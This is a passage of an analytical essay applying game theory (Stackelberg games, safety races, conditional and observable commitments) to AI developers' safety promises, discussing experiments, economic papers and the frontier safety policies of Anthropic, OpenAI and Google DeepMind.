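| Outcome | A releases | B releases | A's payoff | B's payoff |
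|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release at the pre-emption time | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B goes first and A follows | 2.40 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| A binds itself to wait until 2.64 | 2.64 | 2.40 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Both bind themselves to wait until 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

By this calculation, A gains from its own restraint, getting 0.21 instead of 0.15. That gain depends on Qi's assumption that the first row is the outcome without commitment. The assumption is questionable, because a firm that sees its rival release at 0.38 does better to wait until 2.40 than to release at the same moment. If the second row is the right comparison, A gains nothing and loses almost nothing by binding itself. In both cases most of the benefit goes to B and to the public, which gets two good products instead of at least one poor one.

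B stays patient only if A is truly bound. Once B plans to release at 2.40, A could earn 0.50 by releasing just before then, and if B suspected this, it would start to hurry again. So commitment power matters in Qi's model even though the firms are identical, unlike in the symmetric race game. The two models differ in why the rival hurries. Qi's firms would like more time and rush because they fear being overtaken, so removing the threat slows them down. A follower in the race game at p = 0.3 rushes because it wants the prize, and a careful leader only makes the prize easier to win. The effect of a leader's promise depends more on which of these better describes an AI developer than on most details of the promise.

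The result also fails when there is a third firm. In Qi's version with several firms, the followers split the remaining 30%, and the pre-emption time for three firms is about 0.17. If one of the three committed to waiting, the other two would still be racing each other and have no reason to release later than 0.17.

In Qi's analysis of voluntary commitments, both firms can announce earliest release dates before the race begins. If the announcements are cheap talk, meaning that firms can make and break them without penalty, the firms ignore them and race as before. If broken promises are observable and punished, Qi argues that there is an equilibrium in which both firms commit to the same later date, up to 2.40. Social welfare would then rise from −0.587 in the unregulated race to 0.702, close to the best possible 0.705. Qi adds that such cooperation is easier when being first matters less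 and when firms are more patient.

The proof rules out breaking a promise but doesn't cover the case where a firm never makes one. If only A has promised to wait until 2.40, B can earn 0.50 by making no promise and releasing just before then, compared with 0.36 by matching A's promise. Getting both firms to promise would require some way to make each firm's promise depend on the other's.

Qi also assumes that a product becomes safer simply by becoming better, and that a perfect one does no harm. These assumptions suit an AI model that needs more testing and correction, but they suit frontier AI less well if the extra months go into making a model more capable, because greater capability creates some of the dangers that safety commitments address.

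### A laboratory that leads someone else

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate Stackelberg game, in which the leader is an AI laboratory with a new model that is good at finding flaws in software. The laboratory commits to a period during which only defenders may use the model, then releases it to everyone. The followers are a defender who tries to repair the flaws and an attacker who tries to exploit them, neither of them a competing developer.

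The defender has more to do, since it must build, test and distribute a repair and then wait for people to install it. Giving both sides a better model at the same time therefore does little for the defender, but a head start helps. Landolt and colleagues applied this reasoning to Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, using estimates of the models' abilities from a panel of simulated experts. In their analysis, the laboratory's best choice was a head start of 24 weeks, which lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic did give selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release.

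This gives a developer a good reason to delay a public release even if no competitor does the same, but it does not help predict whether a competitor would. The defender and the attacker use whatever the laboratory gives them and have no models of their own to release. The researchers had to assume a fixed weekly cost of waiting, but in a race that cost would depend on what rivals did in the meantime. A competitor that released a similar model to the public in week five would also end the defender's head start. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work.

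### How people respond in the race game

There is much more theory than evidence about how rivals respond. Qi points to December 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks, and moved resources to speed up the next release. OpenAI sped up in response to a rival's advance, but this example doesn't show whether it would have slowed down if Google had.

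The experiment behind the race game is a more controlled test, though it used ordinary people instead of companies. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the task. Participants were paired at random and paid partly according to their results. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe, then saw the other's choice and both players' progress, earnings and risk. A player's risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

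Participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. The 10% group chose Unsafe most often, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the risk level may not explain the whole difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict how they played.

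A rival's previous choice was a better guide to what participants would do. Among those who had chosen Safe in the previous round, a rival's Unsafe choice in that round multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8, which would raise an even chance to about 65%. This fits the idea that safety choices are complements. It is also discouraging for a leader that stays Safe while its rival is Unsafe, because participants in that position tended to give up on caution.

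The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers' pre-planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, gave an estimate less than half as large, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent matching may therefore reflect differences between pairs. The researchers also caution that their results show associations and do not isolate the effect of one player's choice on the next.

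The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, also holds only in some circumstances. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of a player's lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. When the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with slightly more Unsafe play at larger leads. A simpler analysis with one average effect for position found no significant effect.

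Participants in the experiment could not make public promises, which is the larger gap for a developer considering one. They responded to what a rival had done in the last round and never had to decide whether to trust a rival's commitment for the whole race.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race against copies of themselves. They compared 60 players from each of seven models with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, the humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

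The models also differed in what their choices seemed to depend on. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next choice from five facts about the race, and measured how heavily the predictions relied on each fact. The rival's last action accounted for 48% of this reliance for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The predictions for people were only a little better than chance, so their 48% is a large share of a small amount of predictive power. Claude Opus 5's share of 43% may not reflect a response to its rival. It almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, so two copies playing each other would make matching choices even if neither reacted to the other.

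The researchers examined how being ahead or behind affected players' choices in 180 further races with three to five players. Among copies of GPT-5-nano, those in the lead or tied for it chose Unsafe 19.7% of the time and those in last place 33.1%, a pattern that resembles the fear of falling behind. When the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63.2%) than those in last place (50.2%), probably because Unsafe work moves a player forward faster, so the most reckless players end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often in the lead (83.6%) as in last place (86.5%).

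It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this by putting 685 questions to a different and fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97.4% of the questions about the rules, but only 22.2% of those about how a round would change the state of the race and 16.7% of those about the expected payoff.

The instructions affected the models' choices far more than anything a rival did. In the models tested for this, changing the executive's described attitude from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. If a company asked such a model how to answer a competitor's safety promise, the advice would largely reflect the attitude the company had written into the prompt.

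## Can a promise that depends on the rival do better?

An unconditional promise to be Safe fails if the rival does better by exploiting it. The leader can instead make a conditional commitment, which depends on what the rival does. The simplest in the race game is "Safe if you are Safe, otherwise Unsafe". The leader still commits first, but to a rule for responding to the rival rather than to a fixed action. Control theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg game. If the leader can see what the rival is doing, a conditional commitment can lead the rival to choose Safe at much lower levels of risk than an unconditional promise can.

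### A promise to match the rival

At p = 0.3, a follower can get 85.12 by being Unsafe against a Safe leader. It can't get that payoff if the leader has promised to match its choice. The follower then gets 59 if both are Safe and 47.6 if both are Unsafe, so it chooses Safe.

A promise to match works whenever the follower prefers mutual caution to a mutual race. This is true when 59 ≥ 68(1 − p), so p must be at least about 0.132, compared with at least about 0.515 for an unconditional promise. The table gives the leader's payoff when both developers face the same risk.

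| Risk of a setback | No promise | Promise to be Safe | Promise to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 0.3 | 47.6 | 5.4 | 59 |
| 0.6 | 27.2 or 59 | 59 | 59 |

At a risk of 0.1, neither promise makes the follower careful, because both developers would rather race. A leader that promised to be Safe then loses the race, but promising to match does the leader no harm. A leader that doesn't know its rival's payoffs therefore has a strong reason to prefer matching.

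Matching also changes who can lead. An unconditional promise had to come from the developer with the lower risk from its own carelessness. Suppose instead that the leader's risk is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.4, so that an unconditional promise would fail. If the leader promises to match, the follower gets 59 from Safe and 40.8 from Unsafe, so it chooses Safe. The leader doesn't need commitment power, because it would match anyway. Against a Safe rival, it gets 59 from Safe and 48.64 from Unsafe. Against an Unsafe rival, it gets 27.2 from Unsafe and 5.4 from Safe. A company that rates the dangers higher than its rivals do can therefore lead, if the rivals know how it sees its own risk and have to show their choice first.

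### What the leader must see and resist

The leader has to announce how it will react, then see what the follower does before acting itself. That order is hard to arrange in a real race, where both companies work at the same time and each finds out later, if at all, how careful the other has been.

Even a short delay makes the promise much less effective. Suppose the leader starts out Safe and needs one round to discover that the follower is Unsafe. Once the leader switches, both move at the same speed, so the follower keeps its half-step lead and takes the whole prize. At p = 0.3, the follower's expected payoff from being Unsafe is (100 + 2.4 + 8 × 2) × 0.7, or about 82.9, compared with 59 from being Safe. With this delay, the promise works only if p is at least about 0.502, barely below the 0.515 that an unconditional promise needs. The delay matters this much because the winner of the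 race takes everything. A late response would deter more if a small early lead were worth less.

The leader may also miss the carelessness. At p = 0.3, an Unsafe follower gets 47.6 if the leader notices at once and 85.12 if it never does. The follower therefore prefers Safe only if the leader is at least 70% likely to notice. Whether one developer can inspect another that well is a separate problem. It does not arise with an unconditional promise, because a leader that will be Safe regardless does not need to watch the follower.

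Once the follower has complied, the leader can get 85.12 instead of 59 by switching to Unsafe, so at this level of risk its promise to stay Safe has to be enforced somehow. Its threat to be Unsafe if the follower is Unsafe is credible without enforcement, because the leader would then get 47.6 by carrying out the threat and 5.4 by staying Safe.

### Promises made alone and promises made together

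*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) classifies commitments by whether one party can make them alone (unilateral) or several must agree (multilateral), and by whether they are conditional. It counts a promise as conditional if it depends on any outside event, such as a test result, but in the race game only dependence on the rival matters.

A unilateral, unconditional commitment is the easiest kind to make, because a party only has to change its own options or incentives. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's larger proposals, such as common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress,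 depended on other companies and governments acting too.

Unilateral conditional commitments are usually harder to make than unconditional ones, because a party has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. But Dafoe and colleagues point out that a promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does is enough to solve the prisoner's dilemma, which no unconditional promise can do.

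Most conditional commitments in society are probably multilateral, like contracts that take effect only when everyone has signed. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a commitment of this kind, in which AI laboratories would agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, gives the reason for acting jointly: each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting a common pace.

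A joint agreement needs everybody's consent, so a single company can block it by refusing to sign. Separate conditional promises can sometimes achieve the same result. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. US states that join it promise to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same, so no state has to put itself at a disadvantage by going first.

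The same device would fix a problem in Qi's model of release dates, where firm B does best by letting firm A promise to wait and then releasing just before A does. Suppose A's promise takes effect only if B makes the same one. If B refuses, A is free to race, and B gets 0.15 or 0.21, depending on how the race goes, instead of the 0.36 it would get by making the promise.

### Promises that read each other

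If each developer promises to be Safe exactly when the other is, their promises alone do not determine what happens. Both could be Safe or both could be Unsafe, and in either case each would have kept its word.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way around this in his 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a computer program that will choose for it, and each program receives the other's text as input. One possible program plays Safe if the other program's text is identical to its own, and Unsafe otherwise. If both players submit this program, both play Safe and each gets 59 at p = 0.3. If one player submits anything else, it faces an Unsafe rival and gets at most 47.6. Neither gains by switching, so mutual caution is an equilibrium even though the game is a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

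This program is fragile because a single extra space in the other player's text would make it play Unsafe. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues described programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Two of these programs can cooperate even if their code differs.

In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a more general result, the commitment folk theorem. In their model, each player privately picks a commitment device, which specifies what its owner will do against every device the other player might have picked. Each device responds to the other device rather than to the other player's action, which avoids the circularity. Players may also decline to use a device and play the original game. They proved that for any two-player game, some set of devices allows the players to reach every feasible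 and individually rational pair of payoffs in equilibrium. A pair is feasible if the players could produce it by some mixture of their choices, and individually rational if it gives each player at least as much as it could secure against the most hostile play by the other. Tennenholtz proved a similar result for programs.

In the race game at p = 0.3, each developer can guarantee itself 47.6 by being Unsafe. The payoffs of 59 each are therefore attainable, but so are much less equal ones. A leader could demand that the follower always be Safe while being Safe only 79% of the time itself, and threaten to be Unsafe if the follower refuses. The follower would get 47.7 by accepting and 47.6 by refusing, and the leader would get 64.5 if the follower accepted. Conditional commitments therefore make mutual caution possible, but a selfish leader would not choose it.

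Both results assume that each side can read the other's commitment perfectly and that the commitment will execute as written. A rival can read a developer's published policy, but it cannot read the intentions of the people who apply it, and they have discretion over what counts as a sufficient safeguard. Automated contracts come closer to meeting these assumptions. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, note that cryptographic devices already coordinate trading algorithms with millions to billions of dollars at stake, although existing mechanisms have weaknesses in privacy and integrity, and users or intermediaries can manipulate them. Such a contract could hold a developer's deposit and forfeit it after a breach, but somebody would still have to report whether the developer had tested its model properly.

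### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

The clearest conditional commitments by an AI developer are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026). Anthropic describes three scenarios and promises a response to each.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
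| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

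Anthropic sets a high bar for calling a model highly capable. Either the model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the automation of AI research must plausibly have doubled the pace of progress.

When Anthropic is in the lead, its promise depends on how far behind its competitors are, not on how careful they are. In the race game, an Unsafe developer gains half a step per round on a Safe one, so a developer five steps ahead could be Safe for all nine rounds of an average race and still win. The promise gives competitors no reason to be careful, though it may protect the public while only one company has the most dangerous models. Amodei has applied similar reasoning to countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his view that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China,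 because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures comes closest to "Safe if you are Safe". But it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless company releases Anthropic from the promise. If each of four competitors independently had a 90% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 66% chance that all four met it. A competitor's caution also changes what Anthropic must do only if all the others are already careful, which weakens each competitor's incentive to go first.

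General upleveling applies to models at any level of capability, and one competitor is enough to trigger it. A rival that develops a better safeguard can expect Anthropic to try to adopt it, and GovAI welcomed the promise as support for a "race to the top". However, Anthropic does not promise to delay, so the promise mostly covers safeguards that a company can adopt without falling behind its rivals.

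Anthropic itself judges whether any of these scenarios applies, and it acknowledges that it will often have to use its best judgment because it lacks the information to be sure. If it considers the risk from AI across the industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers already impose, it must use its regular risk report to analyse how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. A yearly outside review examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

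When the evidence is unclear, none of the three promises applies, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. As GovAI explains, the earlier policy started from a high level of protection that Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match it. The current policy starts from a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

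These two designs would produce the same behaviour if information were perfect, but when it is imperfect, they differ in which developer bears the loss from a mistake. At p = 0.3, a leader that starts out Safe deters the follower if the leader is at least 70% likely to notice carelessness, and it loses the race when it fails to notice. If the leader starts out Unsafe, a follower that is being Safe must be at least 79% likely to convince the leader of this, and it gets 5.4 if it fails. Anthropic's current design protects Anthropic better, but competitors have to take more of the risk and provide more of the proof.

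### Does the least careful developer set the standard?

OpenAI's competitor clause works in the opposite direction from Appendix A, because it permits weaker safeguards when a rival is careless but does not promise stronger ones when a rival is careful. To use the clause, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to confirm that the risks have changed, announce its adjustment, conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The clause dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying that framework on 1 September 2026, although it had announced a rewrite.

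The trigger for this clause is easier to observe than Anthropic's triggers because a rival's release of a high-risk system is public, although judging the rival's safeguards takes more work. The response is harder to predict because OpenAI says only that it "may" adjust, so a rival deciding whether to cut corners would not know whether OpenAI would respond.

Google DeepMind compares itself with other developers in its ordinary risk assessment. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the company considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them before it releases a model that people could misuse. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It does not list this consideration for models that could greatly speed up AI research. For security against theft, it may accept less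 than its recommended level if its measures match other developers' measures for similar models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, found the framework improved but still reliant on the company's internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

One objection is that clauses like these let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Suppose safeguards could be scored, and two developers with such a clause both scored 10. If a third released a dangerous model with safeguards scoring 6, the first two could drop to 7 and still be more protective. If a fourth then released one with safeguards scoring 3, they could drop to 4. Each adjustment might add little to the existing risk, but together they would remove most of the protection. If several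 companies adopted Google DeepMind's reasoning, two developers with weak safeguards could also each justify them by pointing to the other.

Defenders of these clauses can reply that unconditional promises do not survive competition. Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause because it expected to fall behind less careful rivals, and even that pledge had an escape clause, which GovAI shows widened over time. The original version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's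 change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The race game supports part of this reply. At p = 0.3, a leader that has promised to match its rival gains 26.1 points by breaking that promise when the rival is Safe. A leader that has promised to be Safe whatever happens gains 42.2 points by breaking its promise when the rival is Unsafe. The unconditional promise therefore needs a larger penalty to enforce it. The leader also has the most incentive to break it when the rival is careless, which is when the public most needs one careful developer.

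The harm from a conditional clause depends on why the rival is careless. A rival with a risk of 0.3 is Unsafe because nothing deters it, and a credible promise to match would make both developers careful. A rival with a risk of 0.1 prefers to race whatever the leader promises. Against that rival, a promise to match makes both developers Unsafe, while an unconditional promise would leave only the rival Unsafe. The leader is much better off with the promise to match, but the public probably isn't.

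A developer can limit this damage by combining the two kinds of promise. Anthropic promises to maintain certain protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, and makes only some of its stronger measures conditional. A careless rival can then keep Anthropic's standard from rising, but Anthropic is still committed to that minimum. GovAI considers the current minimum modest and argues that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

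There is less reason to adopt clauses that only permit weaker safeguards. To influence a rival, a conditional promise must offer a reward for being careful or threaten a penalty for being careless. OpenAI's clause and Google DeepMind's comparison do neither very clearly. They mainly protect the company that wrote them from the disadvantage of being the only careful one.

### When both developers want to lead

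So far, one developer has made the promise and the other has responded. But if leading is profitable, both may try it. In Stackelberg's market, a firm that expects to lead makes 6 units. If both firms make 6, the total of 12 drives the price to zero and neither earns anything.

In a 1990 paper, Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky studied endogenous timing, in which firms choose the order of moves themselves. In one of their models, each firm first announces whether it will act early or late. The early firm leads if they choose different times, and otherwise they act simultaneously.

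In Stackelberg's market, a firm earns more by acting early, whether the other acts late (18 instead of 16) or early (16 instead of 9), so both act early and neither leads. In the earlier example of price competition, both firms want one of them to lead, but each prefers to follow, because the follower earns 56.25 and the leader 40.5. Unconditional promises to be careful look more like the price example, where the danger is that each company waits for the other to go first.

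Conditional promises can bring back the contest over who leads. At p = 0.3, each developer wants to be the one demanding full caution from its rival while choosing Safe only 79% of the time itself. If both make that demand, neither meets the other's terms, so both carry out their threats and get 47.6 instead of the 59 they could have had.

In a 2019 essay on what he called the commitment races problem, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this kind of conflict puts pressure on players to commit too soon. A player that learns its rival has already made an irrevocable demand often does best to give in. Each therefore wants to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully about what the other will accept. Players who rush may bind themselves to threats that are disastrous for both.

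The stakes are higher in the version of the race game where two Unsafe developers cause a shared accident. A developer gains by committing to Unsafe first, because its rival then does best to be Safe. If both commit to Unsafe before seeing the other's choice, each gets only 2.6. A promise to match the follower's choice would still persuade a follower that believed it, because the follower would get 59 by being Safe and 2.6 by being Unsafe. But in this version the leader would be reluctant to carry out its threat, since it would get 5.4 by choosing Safe instead. Both the promise to match Safe and the threat to match Unsafe would therefore need enforcement.

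AI companies are less exposed to this problem than the agents in Kokotajlo's argument because they can revise their policies to get out of a clash, though the same freedom makes their promises hard to trust. Two developers that each demand the better share will clash, but two that each promise to match the other can both be Safe if they have a way to start together, such as a trigger that takes effect once both have signed. A developer that expects its rival to set conditions too therefore has a selfish reason to ask only for equal treatment, even though at p = 0.3 this gives up the extra 5.5 points it could have had as the only leader.

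## How clearly must the follower see what the leader does?

A leader that promises to match its rival has to monitor the rival, while an unconditional promise leaves the monitoring to the follower. The Stackelberg model assumes that the follower sees the leader's action perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even a tiny chance of error in what the follower sees can eliminate the leader's advantage, though other economists have since found ways to restore it. The kind of error matters a lot, because a false report of a breach can do more damage than a real breach that nobody notices.

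### A follower that dismisses what it sees

Bagwell's example is a miniature of Stackelberg's market. Each firm can choose only S, its output when one firm leads, or C, its output when both choose at once. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with the leader's first in each cell:

| | Follower S | Follower C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
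| Leader C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

C gives the leader one point more than S whatever the follower does, and the follower does best by matching the leader. If they choose at the same time, both play C and each get 4. If the leader commits to S and the follower sees it, the follower also plays S, and the leader gets 5. The race game with unequal risks has the same structure, with Safe in place of S and Unsafe in place of C, except that the follower also gains from the leader's commitment.

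Now suppose that the follower learns of the leader's choice through a message that is wrong 1% of the time, and that both players know this. Suppose also that the follower is certain the leader will play S. It will then treat a message of "C" as an error, so it will play S whichever message it receives. The leader can work this out, and it gets 6 by playing C instead of 5 by playing S. It therefore plays C, so the follower was wrong to be certain.

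If the follower is certain that the leader will play C instead, it plays C whatever message it receives, and the leader's best response is also C. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, where each player chooses a definite action instead of randomizing. The leader gets 4, as it would have without moving first. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the error rate, so it holds even if only one message in a million is wrong.

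In the race game, a follower that fully trusts a leader's promise to be Safe will dismiss a report that the leader is cutting corners. This trust makes the promise effective, but it also lets the leader break the promise without the follower reacting.

### A leader that cheats now and then

Bagwell recognised that his example has other equilibria if the players can randomise. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that economists had no good reason to consider only pure strategies. They showed that the noisy game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

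In this equilibrium, the follower always plays S after the message "S" and randomises after the message "C". It randomises only if both actions give it the same expected payoff. Let m be the probability, after a "C" message, that the leader really played S. The follower expects 2m + 3(1 − m) from S and m + 4(1 − m) from C. These are equal when m is one half, so a "C" message must be false half the time.

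Let e be the error rate and x the probability that the leader plays S. False "C" messages occur with probability xe, and true ones with probability (1 − x)(1 − e). The two are equal when x = 1 − e. So if 1% of messages are wrong, the leader cheats by playing C 1% of the time, just often enough for the follower to take a "C" message seriously.

The leader must be indifferent between its two actions as well. Cheating always gains it 1 point, but costs it 2 points if the follower switches from S to C as a result. Cheating must therefore raise the chance of a C response by exactly one half. It raises the chance of a "C" message from e to 1 − e, and the follower responds to such a message with C with some probability r. This gives

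(1 − 2e) × r = 1/2, so r = 1/(2 − 4e).

Since r is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so e cannot exceed one quarter. Above that error rate, the leader would cheat even if the follower responded to every warning. Below it, the leader keeps most of its advantage. Its expected payoff is 4.99 when 1% of messages are wrong, 4.875 when 10% are wrong and 4.5 when 25% are wrong, compared with 4 in the simultaneous game.

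Turocy used a computer program to find every equilibrium at a 1% error rate. Besides the pure equilibrium and the one just described, there is a third, in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time and gains almost nothing from moving first.

Economists disagree about which of these equilibria players would reach. In Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how rational players choose among equilibria, they reach the one close to the Stackelberg outcome. Schlag and Oechssler (2000) instead studied players who learn or evolve over time. Almost all the processes they studied could lead to the outcome in which the leader has no advantage, and many led only there.

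The mixed equilibrium is also a strange guide to how a company should act. The leader has no reason to cheat at exactly the required rate, because it does equally well by cheating more or less often. A developer that deliberately broke its safety promise one time in a hundred to keep its rivals alert would also have trouble explaining this to anyone else.

### What people did

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the competing predictions on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The cash payoffs gave players the same incentives as in Bagwell's example. Forty people played in each of three groups, half as leaders and half as followers, for five rounds with a new partner each time. In one group, followers saw the leader's choice. In the other two, they saw only a report of it, which a random draw made wrong 1% of the time in one group and 10% in the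 other. The researchers later ran a ten-round session with 22 more people at the 10% error rate.

| Chance of a wrong message | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

At the 10% error rate, beginners behaved roughly as Bagwell's argument predicts, but most leaders chose S once they had experience. The drop in the group with no errors seems to be a side effect of the game being easy. Huck and Müller thought those players had understood it by the second round and were getting bored.

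The trend arose because the followers mostly took the messages at face value, and the leaders learned that they could rely on this. When the message in the noisy games was "S", the followers played C in only 16 of 212 cases. If they had reasoned as in the pure equilibrium, they would have ignored the messages and played C.

The experiment is good evidence that a little noise does not destroy a leader's advantage among real people. It is weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium, because the leaders' choices were consistent with it but followers received too few "C" messages for the researchers to test their side properly. The players also knew the exact error rate and learned the truth after every round. An AI developer's rival may never learn whether a rumour about the developer's testing was correct, and it may not get ten races to practise in.

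### When the follower has to pay to look

A rival can easily read a company's safety policy, but finding out whether the company follows it could take money and staff. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied a follower that can pay to see the leader's action perfectly and otherwise sees nothing. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it never pays, however low the price. The leader knows the follower won't look, so it acts as it would if both moved at the same time.

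A mixed equilibrium again restores the advantage if the follower loses few enough points by looking. Suppose that looking takes 1 point from the follower in the unequal race game. Looking also saves the follower 21.8 points whenever the leader is secretly Unsafe, so it is worthwhile if the leader cheats at least 4.6% of the time. The leader is indifferent about cheating if the follower looks about 43% of the time. In this equilibrium, the leader still gets an average of 59 points. The arrangement works as long as looking takes less than about 7 points from the follower.

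This remedy depends on the leader having only a few possible actions. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) analyses contests in which each side can put any amount of effort into winning a prize. For any belief the leader holds about the follower, exactly one level of effort is best, so the leader will not randomise. The follower can work out that level and has no reason to look. Any observation cost, however small, therefore destroys the value of moving first, even if the players can use mixed strategies.

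The same is true of Stackelberg's market, where both firms would go back to making 4 units. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), also by Morgan and Várdy, extends the result to price competition, so the price leader in the earlier example would go back to charging 6. A developer can choose among many levels of caution, so these results are more worrying for safety commitments than Bagwell's original example.

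However, the follower will pay to look if it can learn something it could not have worked out. Morgan and Várdy compare lobbying with the long jump. A lobbyist may easily discover that a rival has hired an expensive firm, but nobody knows how well the lobbying has worked until the legislators vote. A long jumper sees how far the previous competitor jumped, which depends on luck as well as effort. Even a jumper who knew exactly how hard the other had tried would want to know the distance. If the follower can see results like that distance at a low enough cost, the leader keeps its whole advantage.

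By analogy, a rival may have more reason to look at a developer's safety test results than at its spending on testing. The developer cannot fully control the results, so a rival cannot deduce them from the developer's incentives.

The follower's view can also fall somewhere between perfect and none. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower buy a more or less precise signal of what the leader does. If the leader is the favourite to win, there is a mixed equilibrium in which it earns even more than it would if the follower could see everything.

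### A follower with doubts

All the negative results assume the follower is certain what the leader will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, consider this unrealistic. One company is rarely sure of another's preferences, beliefs or rationality. A follower with even slight doubts may find information about the leader useful, and if it uses that information, the leader has a reason to behave well.

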